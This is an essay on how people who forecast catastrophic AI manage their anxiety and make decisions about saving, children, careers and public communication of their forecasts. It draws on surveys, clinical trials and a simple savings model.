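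One reader of the essay thought its approach resembled obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). People with OCD repeat a ritual, such as washing or checking, to relieve an anxiety that soon returns. The reader suggested that an ascetic who tries to believe in doom for as many hours a day as possible is performing a mental ritual. The essay had recommended *exposure and response prevention* for people who can think of nothing else. In this treatment, patients face what makes them anxious and refrain from the ritual. The essay took the exposure to be the painful thought of doom. The reader instead proposed spending one to five minutes seriously imagining that p(doom) is close to zero and that you were mistaken. If that is harder to bear than the thought of extinction, the reader may be right, though nobody can diagnose a stranger from an essay.

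Others defend looking away for most of the day. Sarah, in *a defence of slowness at the end of the world*, describes living in two worlds, one that moves at the pace it always has and the "Fast World" of people who expect AI to transform everything within a few years. She can stand the Fast World only for minutes or hours at a time. *A Slow Guide* describes purposely shutting out what one believes as a kind of doublethink. But Sarah does visit the Fast World, and someone who thinks hard about AI for two hours and then plays with their children isn't deceiving themselves.

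*You will be OK* argues that individuals should spend most of their time not worrying as long as the probability of disaster isn't close to one. Its example is the generation of Americans and Russians who grew up under a real threat of nuclear war and went about their lives. People treat traffic accidents the same way when they put on a seat belt and then stop thinking about the risk. But probability seems to be the wrong condition. If nobody could affect a disaster, worrying all day would be no more useful at 99% than at 1%. Worry is useful when it leads people to do something, and it usually doesn't once they have taken basic precautions.

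Some people whose forecasts have improved also need permission to care less about AI safety. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a researcher who was fairly sure that alignment would be solved by default. When he told people, they asked whether he was more than 99% sure and, if not, whether he should keep working for the sake of the remaining 1%. As the essay says, 1% of something huge is still huge. But if the problem has become a hundred times less likely to need his work, it has arguably become a hundred times less important, and he should be able to say so without his friends treating it as desertion.

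### When the client has already weighed the evidence

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), one of the most common treatments for anxiety, often includes an exercise in which clients weigh the evidence for a worrying thought. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Greenberg gave the example of someone who worries that a friend no longer likes them because the friend hasn't replied to a text. When they list the evidence on both sides, they notice that the friend is often slow to reply and was warm last week, and they usually feel better.

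The exercise works because an anxious person has typically jumped to a conclusion without checking it, but a forecaster may have spent years checking theirs. If a therapist asks them to consider the evidence that AI might kill everyone, they can list plenty of it, along with the counterarguments and why they find those unconvincing, and still believe what they did before. They may also conclude that the therapist hasn't understood, as the anxious woman did when her therapist treated her fear as irrational.

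The therapist could still use the same exercise on a different thought. A p(doom) of 20% doesn't imply that taking Sunday off is wrong, that nothing is worth starting, or that one more hour on social media will make anyone safer. Forecasters have rarely examined beliefs like these as carefully as their timelines. They may also have weighed the evidence for AI risk badly, but a therapist is not the right person to find that error.

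Greenberg recommends acceptance for the central fear. He means no longer inwardly protesting that this can't be happening, while still doing whatever one can about it. He imagines a patient who will probably die within a year but can improve the odds by doing everything right. A patient who denies the danger may skip the treatment, and the thought they are pushing away will keep coming back. If they accept that they may well die, they can take the treatment and also have some peace.

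He illustrates how this might work with a bank balance. Someone who had $10,000 and lost $3,000 to a scam feels bad each time they see $7,000 in the account, while someone who had $4,000 and unexpectedly received $3,000 is delighted by the same figure. Each compares the balance with what they are used to. Acceptance changes what people compare their situation with, so someone who had counted on fifty more years begins to count on something less certain. This may be harder for people who had expected to live for millennia, since their expectations have to change much more.

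Clients often resist getting rid of fear altogether, because having none seems wrong when the danger is real. Greenberg asks them a question borrowed from David Burns, a psychiatrist who helped popularise CBT: if you had a dial that controlled your fear, where would you set it? Rodriguez had been saying that intense fear seemed like the correct response to the stakes. When asked about the dial, she immediately said she would turn it down a long way, though not to zero. The question lets people keep their forecast and consider separately how much fear is useful to them.

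Hopelessness may need a different approach. Greenberg recommends *behavioural activation*, in which depressed people schedule activities they used to enjoy, predict how much they will enjoy them, and afterwards record how much they did. They usually enjoy the activities more than they predicted. A client can do this without first settling whether life has a point if the world is ending, a question on which therapist and client might never agree.

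He also advises forecasters who feel alone with their beliefs to stop trying to persuade their relatives about AI, and to tell them instead that the work is disturbing and hard to stop thinking about at night. Relatives who find the forecast absurd can still sympathise with someone who isn't sleeping.

### News, rest and guilt

Many forecasters follow AI news compulsively, and may tell themselves that they are facing their fear. Exposure usually reduces fear, but Greenberg explains why this kind may not, using the example of a friend who flies regularly and is still terrified of flying. The friend studies the weather reports before every trip and cancels if the forecast isn't perfect. From each safe landing he learns only that flying is safe *if* he checks the weather obsessively, so he stays afraid.

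Rodriguez expected some listeners to object that flying really is safe and existential risks aren't. The objection is fair, because people usually learn through exposure that the thing they fear doesn't happen, and they can't learn that about AI. They can perhaps learn that the feeling is bearable. Rodriguez's own answer was that following every piece of news doesn't make anyone safer, and Greenberg agreed. He guessed that at least 97% of the time the reader learns of no new danger and is just reminded of an old one.

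His remedy is a fixed system. For general news he subscribes to a service that sends him one story a day. People who work on AI need more than that, but they can choose a few good sources, read them at set times and ignore the rest. Once they trust the system to catch anything important, they no longer need to keep checking the news. This is probably harder in an unusual month such as November 2026, when some of the news does change people's forecasts, but a forecast that is a day out of date still does little harm.

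Scrolling through social media is also a poor way to rest, because it often leaves people tense. Greenberg suggests replacing it with something that meets the same need and that people will be glad they did, such as walking the dog or calling a friend. A common mistake is to replace it with useful work, which leaves the need for rest unmet. He compares researchers to Olympic athletes, who care enormously about winning but still take days off because training at full effort every day leads to injury. Mowshowitz similarly advises worried people that even on the most extreme timelines he has seen, burnout would have time to harm them.

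Greenberg admits that guilt does get work out of people, at least for a while. One of his podcast guests calls it "dirty fuel". People who learned as children to succeed by berating themselves are afraid to stop, because they have never seen themselves work any other way. Greenberg suggests they try other motives on small tasks first, such as curiosity, a reward or the company of a colleague, and check whether the work suffers. Rodriguez mentioned a less comfortable source of her own guilt, a sense that she was one of the few people who could make a difference. She now thinks it more accurate to say that she has a small part to play, and that a few extra hours this week won't decide anything. This is close to Yudkowsky's advice about not being the subject of the story.

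When Greenberg's team asked respondents what they would tell someone like themselves who was just starting out, many advised working at a sustainable pace and having friends outside the field. They also advised acting on the first signs of trouble, such as bad sleep or fading motivation, to prevent burnout. This advice is sensible but not specific to AI. Greenberg is a mathematician by training, not a therapist, and the interview came out on the same day as his self-help book. The therapists who treat people working on existential risk appear only in Rodriguez's account of what they told her.

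### What researchers have tested

Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial of any of these methods with AI forecasters or AI safety researchers. The evidence consists of what people say helped them, one provider's figures, and trials with people who face other threats.

In Greenberg's survey, people who had tried therapy, medication, or talking to friends and family about the problem were especially likely to say it had helped them most. But people tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many would have felt somewhat better a few months later anyway.

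The same difficulty affects Rethink Wellbeing's claim that participants in its online groups, who practise psychological techniques together, gain 4 to 8 productive hours a week. Six extra hours a week would add up to 276 hours over a 46-week working year, or about seven full working weeks, which would be a large gain from a short course. But suppose someone usually manages 25 productive hours a week and joins a group during a bad month, when they are managing 18. If they return to normal, they will report a gain of seven hours even if the group did nothing. Finding out how much of the gain came from the group would require a comparison with similar people who were still waiting to join. People are also poor judges of their own productive hours, particularly after putting effort into a programme they hoped would increase them.

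The techniques themselves have a better record. In a British trial of 440 depressed adults, published in *The Lancet* in 2016, behavioural activation worked about as well as CBT, even though the staff who delivered it had less training. Most of the patients presumably didn't expect the world to end soon, so the trial can't show whether the method works for someone who is hopeless because of a forecast.

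Trials with seriously ill people come closer to the forecasters' situation, because these patients' fear is realistic. *Acceptance and commitment therapy* (ACT), one of the sources of *A Slow Guide*, teaches people to stop fighting painful thoughts and feelings and to act on what they value even while these are present. The COMMEND trial, which Rebecca Gould and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2024, tested ACT on people with motor neurone disease, which usually kills within a few years. They randomly assigned 191 patients to usual care, either alone or with up to eight sessions of ACT. Six months later, the patients who had received ACT rated their quality of life 0.66 points higher on a ten-point scale than those who had not. That is a moderate effect, and it didn't depend on persuading patients that they weren't going to die.

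The comparison group in COMMEND received no extra attention, so part of the benefit may have come from regular conversations with a kind professional. A British trial with advanced cancer patients compared ACT with sessions of ordinary talk and found no clear advantage for ACT, but its 42 participants were too few to establish whether there is one.

Unlike motor neurone disease in people who already have it, the threat that forecasters fear may never arrive. In this they resemble people who have finished cancer treatment and fear that the cancer will return. ConquerFear, an Australian programme for these patients, combines acceptance with exercises in directing attention, and helps them settle on a reasonable amount of checking for symptoms, much as Greenberg recommends for news. In a trial of 222 cancer survivors published in 2017, fear fell more among those in the programme than among those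 taught relaxation techniques, and the difference remained six months later. This is probably the best evidence that therapy can reduce the fear of a real but uncertain danger.

Standard CBT has had mixed results with the seriously ill. In a British trial of 230 people with advanced cancer and depression, adding CBT to usual care made no detectable difference. But about a third of the patients offered CBT never attended a session, and other studies have found that it helps people with cancer, so the trial doesn't establish that examining one's thoughts is useless when the threat is real.

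A trial with forecasters would be feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in COMMEND, researchers would need about 150 people, split into two equal groups, from a field of at least a thousand. A provider with a waiting list could randomly choose who starts first. Besides distress, the researchers should record how much work participants do and how good it is. Many forecasters fear that if they accepted the danger, they would stop fighting it. Greenberg is confident that they wouldn't, but we can't check this from the trials with patients, because those patients weren't expected to find a cure.

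## Saving, children and careers under a short timeline

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, said on a podcast in autumn 2026 that he doesn't save for retirement. He has a 401(k), a tax-favoured American retirement account, from his time at Google, but he hasn't paid into it for about ten years. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, quotes him putting the chance that humanity has less than a decade left at more than 50%. He had already told The Atlantic in August 2025 that he wasn't paying into the account.

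People can't normally pay into a former employer's 401(k), and Soares left Google in 2014, so the neglected account is less striking than it sounds. But he could have saved elsewhere, and $10,000 set aside each year for a decade would have grown to about $138,000 at a 7% annual return. A forecaster who stops saving early forgoes a sum like that even if the forecast turns out to be right.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave a different reason for skipping his 401(k) in Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023). He thought AI might cause a war or some other disaster and wanted to be able to reach his money if it did, which is a reason to keep savings accessible rather than to spend them. Two years later, he gave The Atlantic a reason closer to Soares's.

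Others are running their savings down. *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (2026), a post on the Chinese blog 不懂经, translates a Business Insider report in which Daniel Kokotajlo said he had less money each year than the year before. In the same report, an AI researcher under the pseudonym Henry gives a third of his income to AI safety charities and has given up dating to concentrate on the work. He is also building a shelter against engineered diseases for less than $10,000, with a pressurised tent, air filters and three years of food.

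One forecaster in *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, the EA Forum thread from before GPT-4, opted out of workplace pensions after his timeline "collapsed" in 2020. He and his wife also put off having a second child, though they both wanted one. He was spending two-thirds of his time in San Francisco while his wife and child lived in Boston. If he had still held his 2019 timeline of 30 years, he would probably have settled in Boston, even if his work suffered somewhat.

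Many people with similar worries have changed much less. Another person in the thread still saved for retirement but spent more freely. In November, Annapurna (2026) asked on LessWrong, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* Both people who replied favoured saving.

### How much to save if the money may never matter

A simple model shows how far a forecast should change a person's saving. Someone has a fixed sum to divide between now and later, and saves a share *s* of it. With probability *p*, the savings will matter later. Otherwise the person will be dead, or so rich that the savings make no difference. Assume logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of spending adds the same amount of satisfaction, and ignore investment returns and impatience. The person should choose *s* to make

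ln(1 − *s*) + *p* ln(*s*)

as large as possible. At the best choice, moving one more dollar from now to later gains exactly as much as it loses, so 1/(1 − *s*) = *p*/*s*. Solving for *s* gives

*s* = *p*/(1 + *p*).

The table's last column is for someone who will also have other income later, such as a state pension, worth 20% of the sum they are dividing.

| Chance that savings will matter (*p*) | Share to save | Share to save with other income later |
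|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 40% |
| 80% | 44% | 33% |
| 50% | 33% | 20% |
| 20% | 17% | 0% |
| 10% | 9% | 0% |

The 50% saving rate shouldn't be taken literally, because it assumes that "now" and "later" are equally important, but the proportions are more useful. Halving the chance that savings will matter, from 100% to 50%, reduces saving by only a third. Someone with nothing else to live on would be justified in saving almost nothing only if they were nearly certain that savings won't matter.

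Most people do have other income, though, so they need much less certainty to justify not saving. If *b* is that income as a fraction of the sum, the best share to save is (*p* − *b*)/(1 + *p*), which reaches zero when *p* falls to *b*. Someone whose pension rights and earlier savings are worth 40% of the sum can sensibly stop saving at *p* = 40%. Soares puts his chance of having even ten more years below 50% and still has the Google account, so his decision may be consistent with his forecast.

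One person who replied to Annapurna argued that someone with an 80% chance of being dead in two years still needs a plan for the other 20%. Under the model, someone with those odds would still save, but 17% of the sum instead of 50%, leaving more to spend on things like holidays.

Some people seem to cut their saving by more than their forecast justifies. One person in the EA Forum thread used to aim to save 70% of their income but was now happy with 30–50%, because they gave a "nontrivial" probability to transformative AI within ten years. The model fits a 70% saver if the later period counts 2.33 times as much as the present. Cutting to 30–50% then makes sense if *p* has fallen to between 18% and 43%. If "nontrivial" meant a 20% chance, *p* would still be 80%, and the model implies saving about 65%. Perhaps they had never much liked saving 70%, and the forecast gave them a reason to stop.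 A former early-retirement enthusiast in *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?* admits to something similar. They had accepted "enormous quality of life hits" to save, then took time off work and found that it didn't suit them.

### If AI makes capital valuable, or makes everyone rich

The chance that savings won't matter is larger than p(doom), because it also includes futures in which nobody needs them. On Scott Alexander's numbers, utopia is a stronger reason than doom to save less, if it arrives in time for retirement. With only his 20% chance of doom, *p* is 80% and the model recommends saving 44%. Adding his 40% chance of utopia lowers *p* to 40% and the recommended share to 29%.

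Elon Musk has predicted that within a decade or two AI will create such abundance that people won't need to save for retirement. Schrager (2026), in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, replies that the basic laws of economics will still apply, though she is optimistic about AI and owns shares in an index fund. *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* gives some reasons why money might matter less. Once goods are abundant, people may mainly lack time, as billionaires already do, and governments may limit what capital can buy.

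There is also a popular argument for saving *more*. If AI takes over most work, wages may collapse while the owners of companies and computers grow rich. People who have no assets by then might never be able to earn enough to buy any, and would become what online discussions call a "permanent underclass". The other person who answered Annapurna thought anyone who expects this should try to stay out of that underclass.

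In the model, high returns on capital don't by themselves change how much a person should save. If savings will grow tenfold, each dollar saved buys more, but the person also needs fewer of them, and with logarithmic utility the two effects cancel. The loss of wages does change the amount. At *p* = 50%, someone who had expected to work into old age would have to save 33% instead of 20%, moving from the last column of the table to the middle one.

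In *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, a recently qualified doctor in India expects AI to turn out either very well or very badly, and thinks money will be useless in both cases. They still save in case AI arrives slowly and puts people out of work for years, which they consider less likely. They also plan to emigrate, hoping to become a citizen of a country rich enough to support people without jobs before it stops admitting immigrants.

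Anyone who does save is probably better off using a retirement account, even if they don't expect to retire. A commenter on tobyj's *No one in my org puts money in their pension* points out that money in American retirement accounts is easier to withdraw than it seems. People pay into a Roth 401(k) from income that has already been taxed. After leaving a job, they can usually move the money into an individual account and withdraw their own contributions tax-free. The law also protects much of the money from creditors if the saver goes bankrupt. This answers most of Hendrycks's worry about access, unless the banks collapse.

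Employer matching strengthens the case for saving in a retirement account. If an employer matches a worker's $100 with another $100, the worker can leave the job, pay the usual 10% penalty for early withdrawal, and still have $180 before income tax. Refusing the match makes sense only for people who need their $100 immediately or expect the world to end before they leave the job.

An AI safety researcher told tobyj at a London party in 2022 that none of his colleagues took more than the minimum pension. Under British rules, even the minimum is usually 8% of most of a worker's pay, including the employer's share, so tobyj's essay doesn't show that a whole organisation stopped saving, despite its title. Several readers replied that they were still paying into their pensions, and one joked that people working to prevent catastrophe could think of a pension as a performance bonus. Another reader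 regretted every dollar they had put in. They explained in early 2024 that their median date for transformative AI had barely moved, but that they no longer gave much chance to very late dates. The chance of a late date is the right thing to consider, because a pension pays off only if ordinary life lasts for decades.

### Whether to have children

A decision about children is harder to reverse than one about savings, and it affects somebody who can't be consulted. Kokotajlo has written that he didn't have a second child because his probability of AGI by 2040 had risen from 30% to more than 70%. He thought the choice depended largely on whether a person was working to reduce the danger and whether a baby would interfere with that work. He seems to have had another child since, as he mentioned "my wife and my kids" in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025).

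Other people with short timelines have had children all along. A former CFAR employee who had worked at MIRI for about four years announced that they were having a baby that year. They placed themselves among "the doomiest of doom-forecasters". Sam Altman told Bloomberg that becoming a father had "totally rewired" his priorities (Smith, 2025, *Sam Altman says colleagues are glad he’s a dad now*).

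The main harm to parents is fear. In *Would you have a baby in 2024*, a LessWrong discussion, one person called having children "basically a freeroll", a bet one can't lose, because the child has a wonderful life if AI goes well, and if AI kills everyone, it won't matter whether one had children. Another replied that it would matter to the child, and that parents would spend the years until then in much greater anguish.

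A subtler worry is that AI could destroy humanity after parents have gone through the exhausting early years but before they have enjoyed most of the rewards. On Alexander's timeline, this is a weak reason not to have a child. A baby conceived now would turn three in 2030, and he gives AGI about a 36% chance of arriving by then. Multiplying that by his p(doom) gives a risk of about 7% that AI destroys humanity before the hard years are over. The same calculation gives 15% by the child's eighteenth birthday in 2045. Both figures are overestimates, because he expects the point of no return to come some time after AGI.

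Having a child may be rewarding from the start. A woman in the same discussion used to think that a child wouldn't be worth having if the world ended within a few years. A month after her first was born, she felt that it would have been worth it even if the world ended the next day, though a mother with a month-old baby is unlikely to be neutral about this. By the time of the discussion, she was expecting her second.

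People with much more pessimistic forecasts reach different conclusions. The forecaster in *Mourning a life without AI* has a p(doom) of about two-thirds and takes "having a family" to mean raising a child to 18, which he may not get the chance to do. Someone replied that the chance of his family dying within 20 years was far below 1%. Their disagreement was about AI, so arguments about parenthood couldn't have settled it.

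Some parents also consider the question from the child's side. Julia Wise writes in *Raising children on the eve of AI* that a reasonably happy life cut short seems clearly better to her than never being born. Her friend's parents asked their priest in the 1980s whether they could have a child despite the risk of nuclear war, and he said yes. One parent on LessWrong asked their children, aged 9 and 7, and both said they were very glad to exist even if everyone died in the next few years. Their answers are weak evidence, since few happy children would say anything else.

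Critics reply that nobody deliberately has a child they know will die of cancer at ten, and that the child might feel cheated of growing up. The comparison fits a parent who is 99% sure of doom much better than one who puts the risk at 15%. Until about two centuries ago, nearly half of all children died before adulthood, and few people now think those parents wronged their children by having them. But those deaths were spread across families, and most parents who lost a child had others who lived. I think Wise is right that a life that is likely to be good doesn't harm the person who lives it. But not being conceived doesn't harm anyone either, so her argument permits having children without creating a duty to have them.

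People who decide against children may also regret it if the forecast is wrong, and forecasts can change within months. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo and his colleagues had moved their date for superintelligence back to 2034. By late November, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gave a better than even chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029, while the researcher Ege Erdil gave about 20%.

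Waiting for better evidence about AI before having children is much riskier for some people than for others. A 25-year-old can wait five years and still expect to have children, perhaps in a much safer and richer world, but a 39-year-old woman who waits that long may lose her chance, whatever happens to AI. Freezing her eggs doesn't reliably preserve the option, and it becomes less reliable the older she is when she freezes them.

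### Leaving university and choosing a career

Joshua Clymer was in his second year at Columbia University, studying mathematics and computer science, when he decided to take a gap year. By May 2023 he was at the Center for AI Safety and didn't think he would go back. He expected AI to replace most jobs within twenty years, and he told Marketplace that spending two of those years finishing his degree seemed like a waste. A colleague in his office had left Stanford for similar reasons.

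Clymer's forecast about jobs is a weak reason to leave Columbia, since two more years there would still have given him up to eighteen years to use the degree. His wish to work on AI safety while it could still help is a better reason. He later became an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, so leaving doesn't seem to have hurt his career. But Marketplace found him because he already had a position at a leading organisation, and students who left and didn't get one are harder to find.

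Nobody seems to have counted the students who leave university because of AI, but those who leave to work on AI safety must be few. If the field employs 4,000 people and one in ten abandoned a degree, that makes 400 people, while the United States has about 19 million students. Others may leave to start AI companies, or because they think no degree will be worth having. But American universities haven't reported any mass departure, and more than three-quarters of the students who started in 2023 were still enrolled a year later.

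Some parents are making similar bets for their children. Anton Korinek, an economist who studies AI, and his wife, Sharon, told Marketplace they weren't saving for college for their children, then 8 and 6, and were taking an expensive extra holiday instead. The older child will turn 18 in about 2033, a year before Alexander's median forecast for AGI, so the Korineks may well need the money for college.

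People who want to reduce the danger have to decide whether they have time to get better at that work first. *Timelines to what* considers a master's degree that would make someone 40% more effective in every later year. It suggests that, compared with a world where transformative AI arrives between 2029 and 2036, work on the risks does three times as much good if AI arrives before 2029 and a third as much if it arrives after 2036. The table applies these weights to someone who could start work in January 2027 or first spend two years on the degree. It assumes that work stops counting once AI arrives.

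| AI arrives at the end of | Chance | Value of a year's work | Years of work without the degree | Years of work with it, times 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 25% | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2036 | 25% | 1 | 10 | 11.2 |
| 2046 | 50% | 1/3 | 20 | 25.2 |

If every year's work were equally valuable, the degree would come out ahead, with an average of 15.4 against 13 for starting immediately. When the years are weighted, starting immediately comes out slightly ahead, by 7.3 to 7.0. The result therefore depends on the weights, which may be totally wrong, according to the proposal. Someone with a timeline like this could reasonably choose either.

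A more common mistake is to treat the median date as a deadline. A commenter on *Enough about AI timelines* has seen people drop good long projects for worse short ones because they thought a project would count only if they finished it before the median. But a five-year project may do some good in its second year, and AI may well arrive after the median. The Indian doctor is less strict, and avoids only specialities that take more than ten years of training.

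### Does an unchanged life show disbelief?

The psychologist Paul Bloom heard a computer science professor tell a festival audience that there was a 99% chance of AI wiping out humanity in about ten years. Bloom later asked him whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education. The professor dodged the question, and Bloom suspected that the professor's views didn't affect how he lived. *You can't really bet on doom* retells the story and adds that the economists Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen have challenged worried people to back their predictions with money.

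The higher someone's p(doom), the more an unchanged life suggests that they don't believe it. At 99%, *p* is 1%, and the model recommends saving 1% of the sum instead of 50%. Bloom could fairly ask a professor who believed that forecast why he still saved normally. At a p(doom) of 20%, the share falls only from 50% to 44%, a change that even a close friend wouldn't notice. Bloom's challenge therefore works against the most extreme forecasters but has little force against people like Alexander.

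Betting doesn't test belief very well either. In 2017 Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity survives until 2030. This was effectively a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. But nobody repays any loan if the world ends, so someone who expects doom would do better to borrow at a lower rate. They also may not want to borrow at all, since a person who enjoys their life may have little use for extra cash.

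*You can’t really bet on doom* gives several other reasons why people who sincerely expect catastrophe might carry on as normal. They may be right about the catastrophe but wrong about the year, and someone who spends everything by 2030 will have nothing to live on if the world ends in 2032. Different disasters also call for opposite preparations. Tinned food might help after a pandemic but is no use against extinction, while mass unemployment would make savings especially valuable. Forecasters trying to persuade governments also have a reason to look ordinary, because officials may not trust someone who has spent their pension on a bunker.

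The essay also cites research finding that people who learn they are dying change their non-medical spending surprisingly little. This is good evidence that people can believe they are dying without spending accordingly. The comparison is imperfect, because dying people often want to leave money to their families, while someone who expects everyone to die has no heirs to save for.

Some people change nothing because they already live as they want to. When CyrilB (2025) asked the EA Forum *Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines?*, one person replied by asking what that would even look like. A university teacher who thought AI might soon become a great threat planned to carry on as before, because they loved their job and their family and felt there was nothing else they had to do before they died. Soares admires an essay in which C. S. Lewis hoped that if an atomic bomb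 came, people would be playing tennis rather than cowering, though Soares would also have people lobby for treaties.

Changed behaviour is also weak evidence of belief. About a quarter of American adults who haven't retired have no retirement savings, and AI is hardly ever the reason. In the late 1950s Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation. *No Need for Retirement When Utopia Is Around the Corner* (Nielsen, 2026) quotes his account of how he and a colleague, both in their late twenties, turned down RAND's very generous retirement plan because they didn't expect to live to collect it. Ellsberg clearly believed this, but the intelligence reports that frightened him had wildly overestimated the number of Soviet missiles, and he lived to be 92.

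## Whether forecasters should tell the public what they expect

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, sometimes heard from people who had stopped saving for retirement because they were sure AI would kill them within 10 to 20 years. Others had stopped because they expected AI to provide for them. The Decoder reports that he blamed "AI doomers" and believers in the Singularity, and compared both to doomsday cults. Unlike Nate Soares, who stopped saving because of his own forecast, the people Chollet described had presumably relied on someone else's. Whoever made those forecasts bears some responsibility for their decision to stop saving.

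The usual term for this problem, *information hazard*, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *Information Hazards* (2011). It means a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm directly or enable somebody to cause it.

Information can hurt the person who receives it, as when a diagnosis makes a patient miserable. Bostrom calls this a *psychological reaction hazard*. A vivid description may set off feelings that the same facts in dry prose would not. Information can also help people harm others. Learning that a fission bomb is possible, for example, may be all the guidance a capable weapons programme needs. Even repeating public facts can be dangerous if it draws attention to the ones most useful for doing harm, which Bostrom calls an *attention hazard*. A kinder tone may protect a frightened listener, but it doesn't prevent these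 harms to other people.

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so forecasts fit it awkwardly. Nobody knows yet whether a predicted date for AGI in the 2030s is right. But it can already be true that a senior researcher gives AGI a 50% chance by 2030, and that fact may frighten or excite people even if AGI comes much later. Bostrom lists the ways information can do harm and deliberately doesn't weigh them against its benefits, so calling a forecast an information hazard doesn't settle whether to publish it.

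### Despair, and what patients do with bad news

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained that predictions of doom harm the people who hear them. He thought people who know technology respond to a danger by looking for a technical solution, while most others feel powerless. Pessimists, he wrote, "just get depressed and give up, awaiting their fate". He accepted that a frightening risk can be real and that fear can motivate people to solve it, but he thought these predictions were having the opposite effect.

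LeCun and Chollet were reacting to posts from the chat server of PauseAI, which campaigns to pause AI development. One member described months of grief, and another had trouble sleeping, eating and focusing. They were clearly suffering, but they had joined a campaign, so they are poor examples of people who give up. A critic had selected the posts but acknowledged that the warnings didn't affect every member in the same way.

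Nobody seems to have studied whether members of the public become depressed in the months after they first hear an AI forecast. The closest evidence is medical, because doctors have long disagreed about whether to tell patients that they are dying. In 2008 Alexi Wright and colleagues published a study of 332 Americans with advanced cancer, 123 of whom recalled discussing with their doctor what care they would want at the end. About 8% of those patients had major depression, compared with 6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The patients who recalled the discussion were much less likely to spend their last week on a ventilator (1.6% against 11%), so it seems to have helped them plan.

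In 2015 Andrea Enzinger and colleagues reported on 590 patients who also had advanced cancer. About 71% wanted to know their life expectancy, but fewer than one in five remembered a doctor giving an estimate. Those who did were no sadder or more anxious than the rest, after adjustment for other differences.

Doctors may, however, give estimates mainly to patients who seem able to bear them. In an experiment that avoided this problem, Liesbeth van Vliet and colleagues asked 104 women, about half of whom had had breast cancer, to watch a filmed consultation and imagine being the patient. An explicit prognosis left the women less anxious and less uncertain than a vague one, though imagining a prognosis is much easier than living with one.

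Someone who reads an AI forecast learns a probability, as a healthy person does from a genetic test. Robert Green and colleagues studied 162 healthy adults who each had a parent with Alzheimer's disease, and randomly chose which of them would learn whether they carried a gene variant that raises the risk. There was no known way to prevent the disease. Over the following year, the people who received their result were on average no more anxious or depressed than those who didn't. But they had all volunteered, a professional explained the result to them, and the researchers had excluded anyone who was already very distressed. People who see a newspaper headline about extinction have none of these protections.

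In a 1992 study of 135 Canadians at risk of Huntington's disease, which is fatal and has no cure, people who learned that they probably carried the gene were less depressed a year after testing than those who had declined the test or whose results were inconclusive. Bad news may be easier to live with than not knowing. But an AI forecast offers little of that relief, because someone who hears of a 20% chance of catastrophe at an uncertain date still mostly doesn't know what will happen, like the people in the study who did worst.

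Together, the medical studies count against LeCun's assumption that most people collapse when they hear something frightening, but they are weak evidence of how a teenager would react to finding the forecast alone on a phone.

### Attracting money to the thing one fears

People who warn about AI can also bring it closer, because an investor may read "this could end the world" as "this will be extremely powerful". This has arguably happened already. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met one of its founders at an event held by Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, which later became MIRI. Jaan Tallinn, a leading donor to rationalist organisations, also invested early. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, which was worried about AI risk, committed $30 million to OpenAI. Sam Altman has since credited Yudkowsky with doing more than anyone else to speed up AGI.

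The critic Richard Seymour thinks the same thing is happening now on a much larger scale. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), he argues that warnings of extinction are "criti-hype", meaning criticism that both depends on hype and adds to it. He doesn't doubt that the researchers who give these warnings are sincere, and his argument doesn't depend on whether they are. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes how companies can also benefit by calling for regulation of dangerous future systems while avoiding rules for the ones they already sell.

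Worries about speeding up AI have kept some people quiet, including Jessica Taylor, whose colleagues discouraged her from publishing a forecast. Andy Jones published his in 2020, using public figures to show how easily the largest companies could afford a far bigger GPT-3. The post was a clear attention hazard, since it could have drawn those companies' attention to the opportunity, yet nine months later nobody had announced such a project. This suggests that a persuasive essay is far from enough to get a company to spend a billion dollars, though one harmless post doesn't prove that such posts are safe.

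The danger has probably shrunk since then. When hardly anyone took AGI seriously, persuading one rich person could help to create a company. In late 2026, the leading companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and their investors already know that AI matters. These people would learn little from another forecast, but a voter or a legislator might still learn something new. Technical detail is the exception, because a forecaster who explains which training method will produce the next advance may help a competitor, while one who gives only a date and a probability probably won't.

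Warnings might also lead governments to race each other, because officials who decide that AI will determine the future may want their own military to have it first. One study of American and Dutch audiences, *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, found that media items about extinction made people more aware of the risk but did not increase the share who favoured military involvement in AI. That is mildly reassuring about the public, but nobody has run the same experiment on military leaders, and a defence ministry can start a programme without a change in public opinion.

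### Dates that pass without incident

Forecasters who name a year risk losing their audience if the year passes without the event they predicted. False alarms can do harm even when the danger is real. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found more deaths in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation rise in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths, presumably because people had learned not to take shelter.

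A weather service issues thousands of warnings, though, so residents soon learn how often it is right, whereas one or two predicted dates for AGI are too few to show how reliable a forecaster is. Even if a forecaster is exactly right to give a 10% chance of catastrophe, there is a 90% chance that none occurs. The public may then remember only the frightening part and conclude that the forecaster was wrong.

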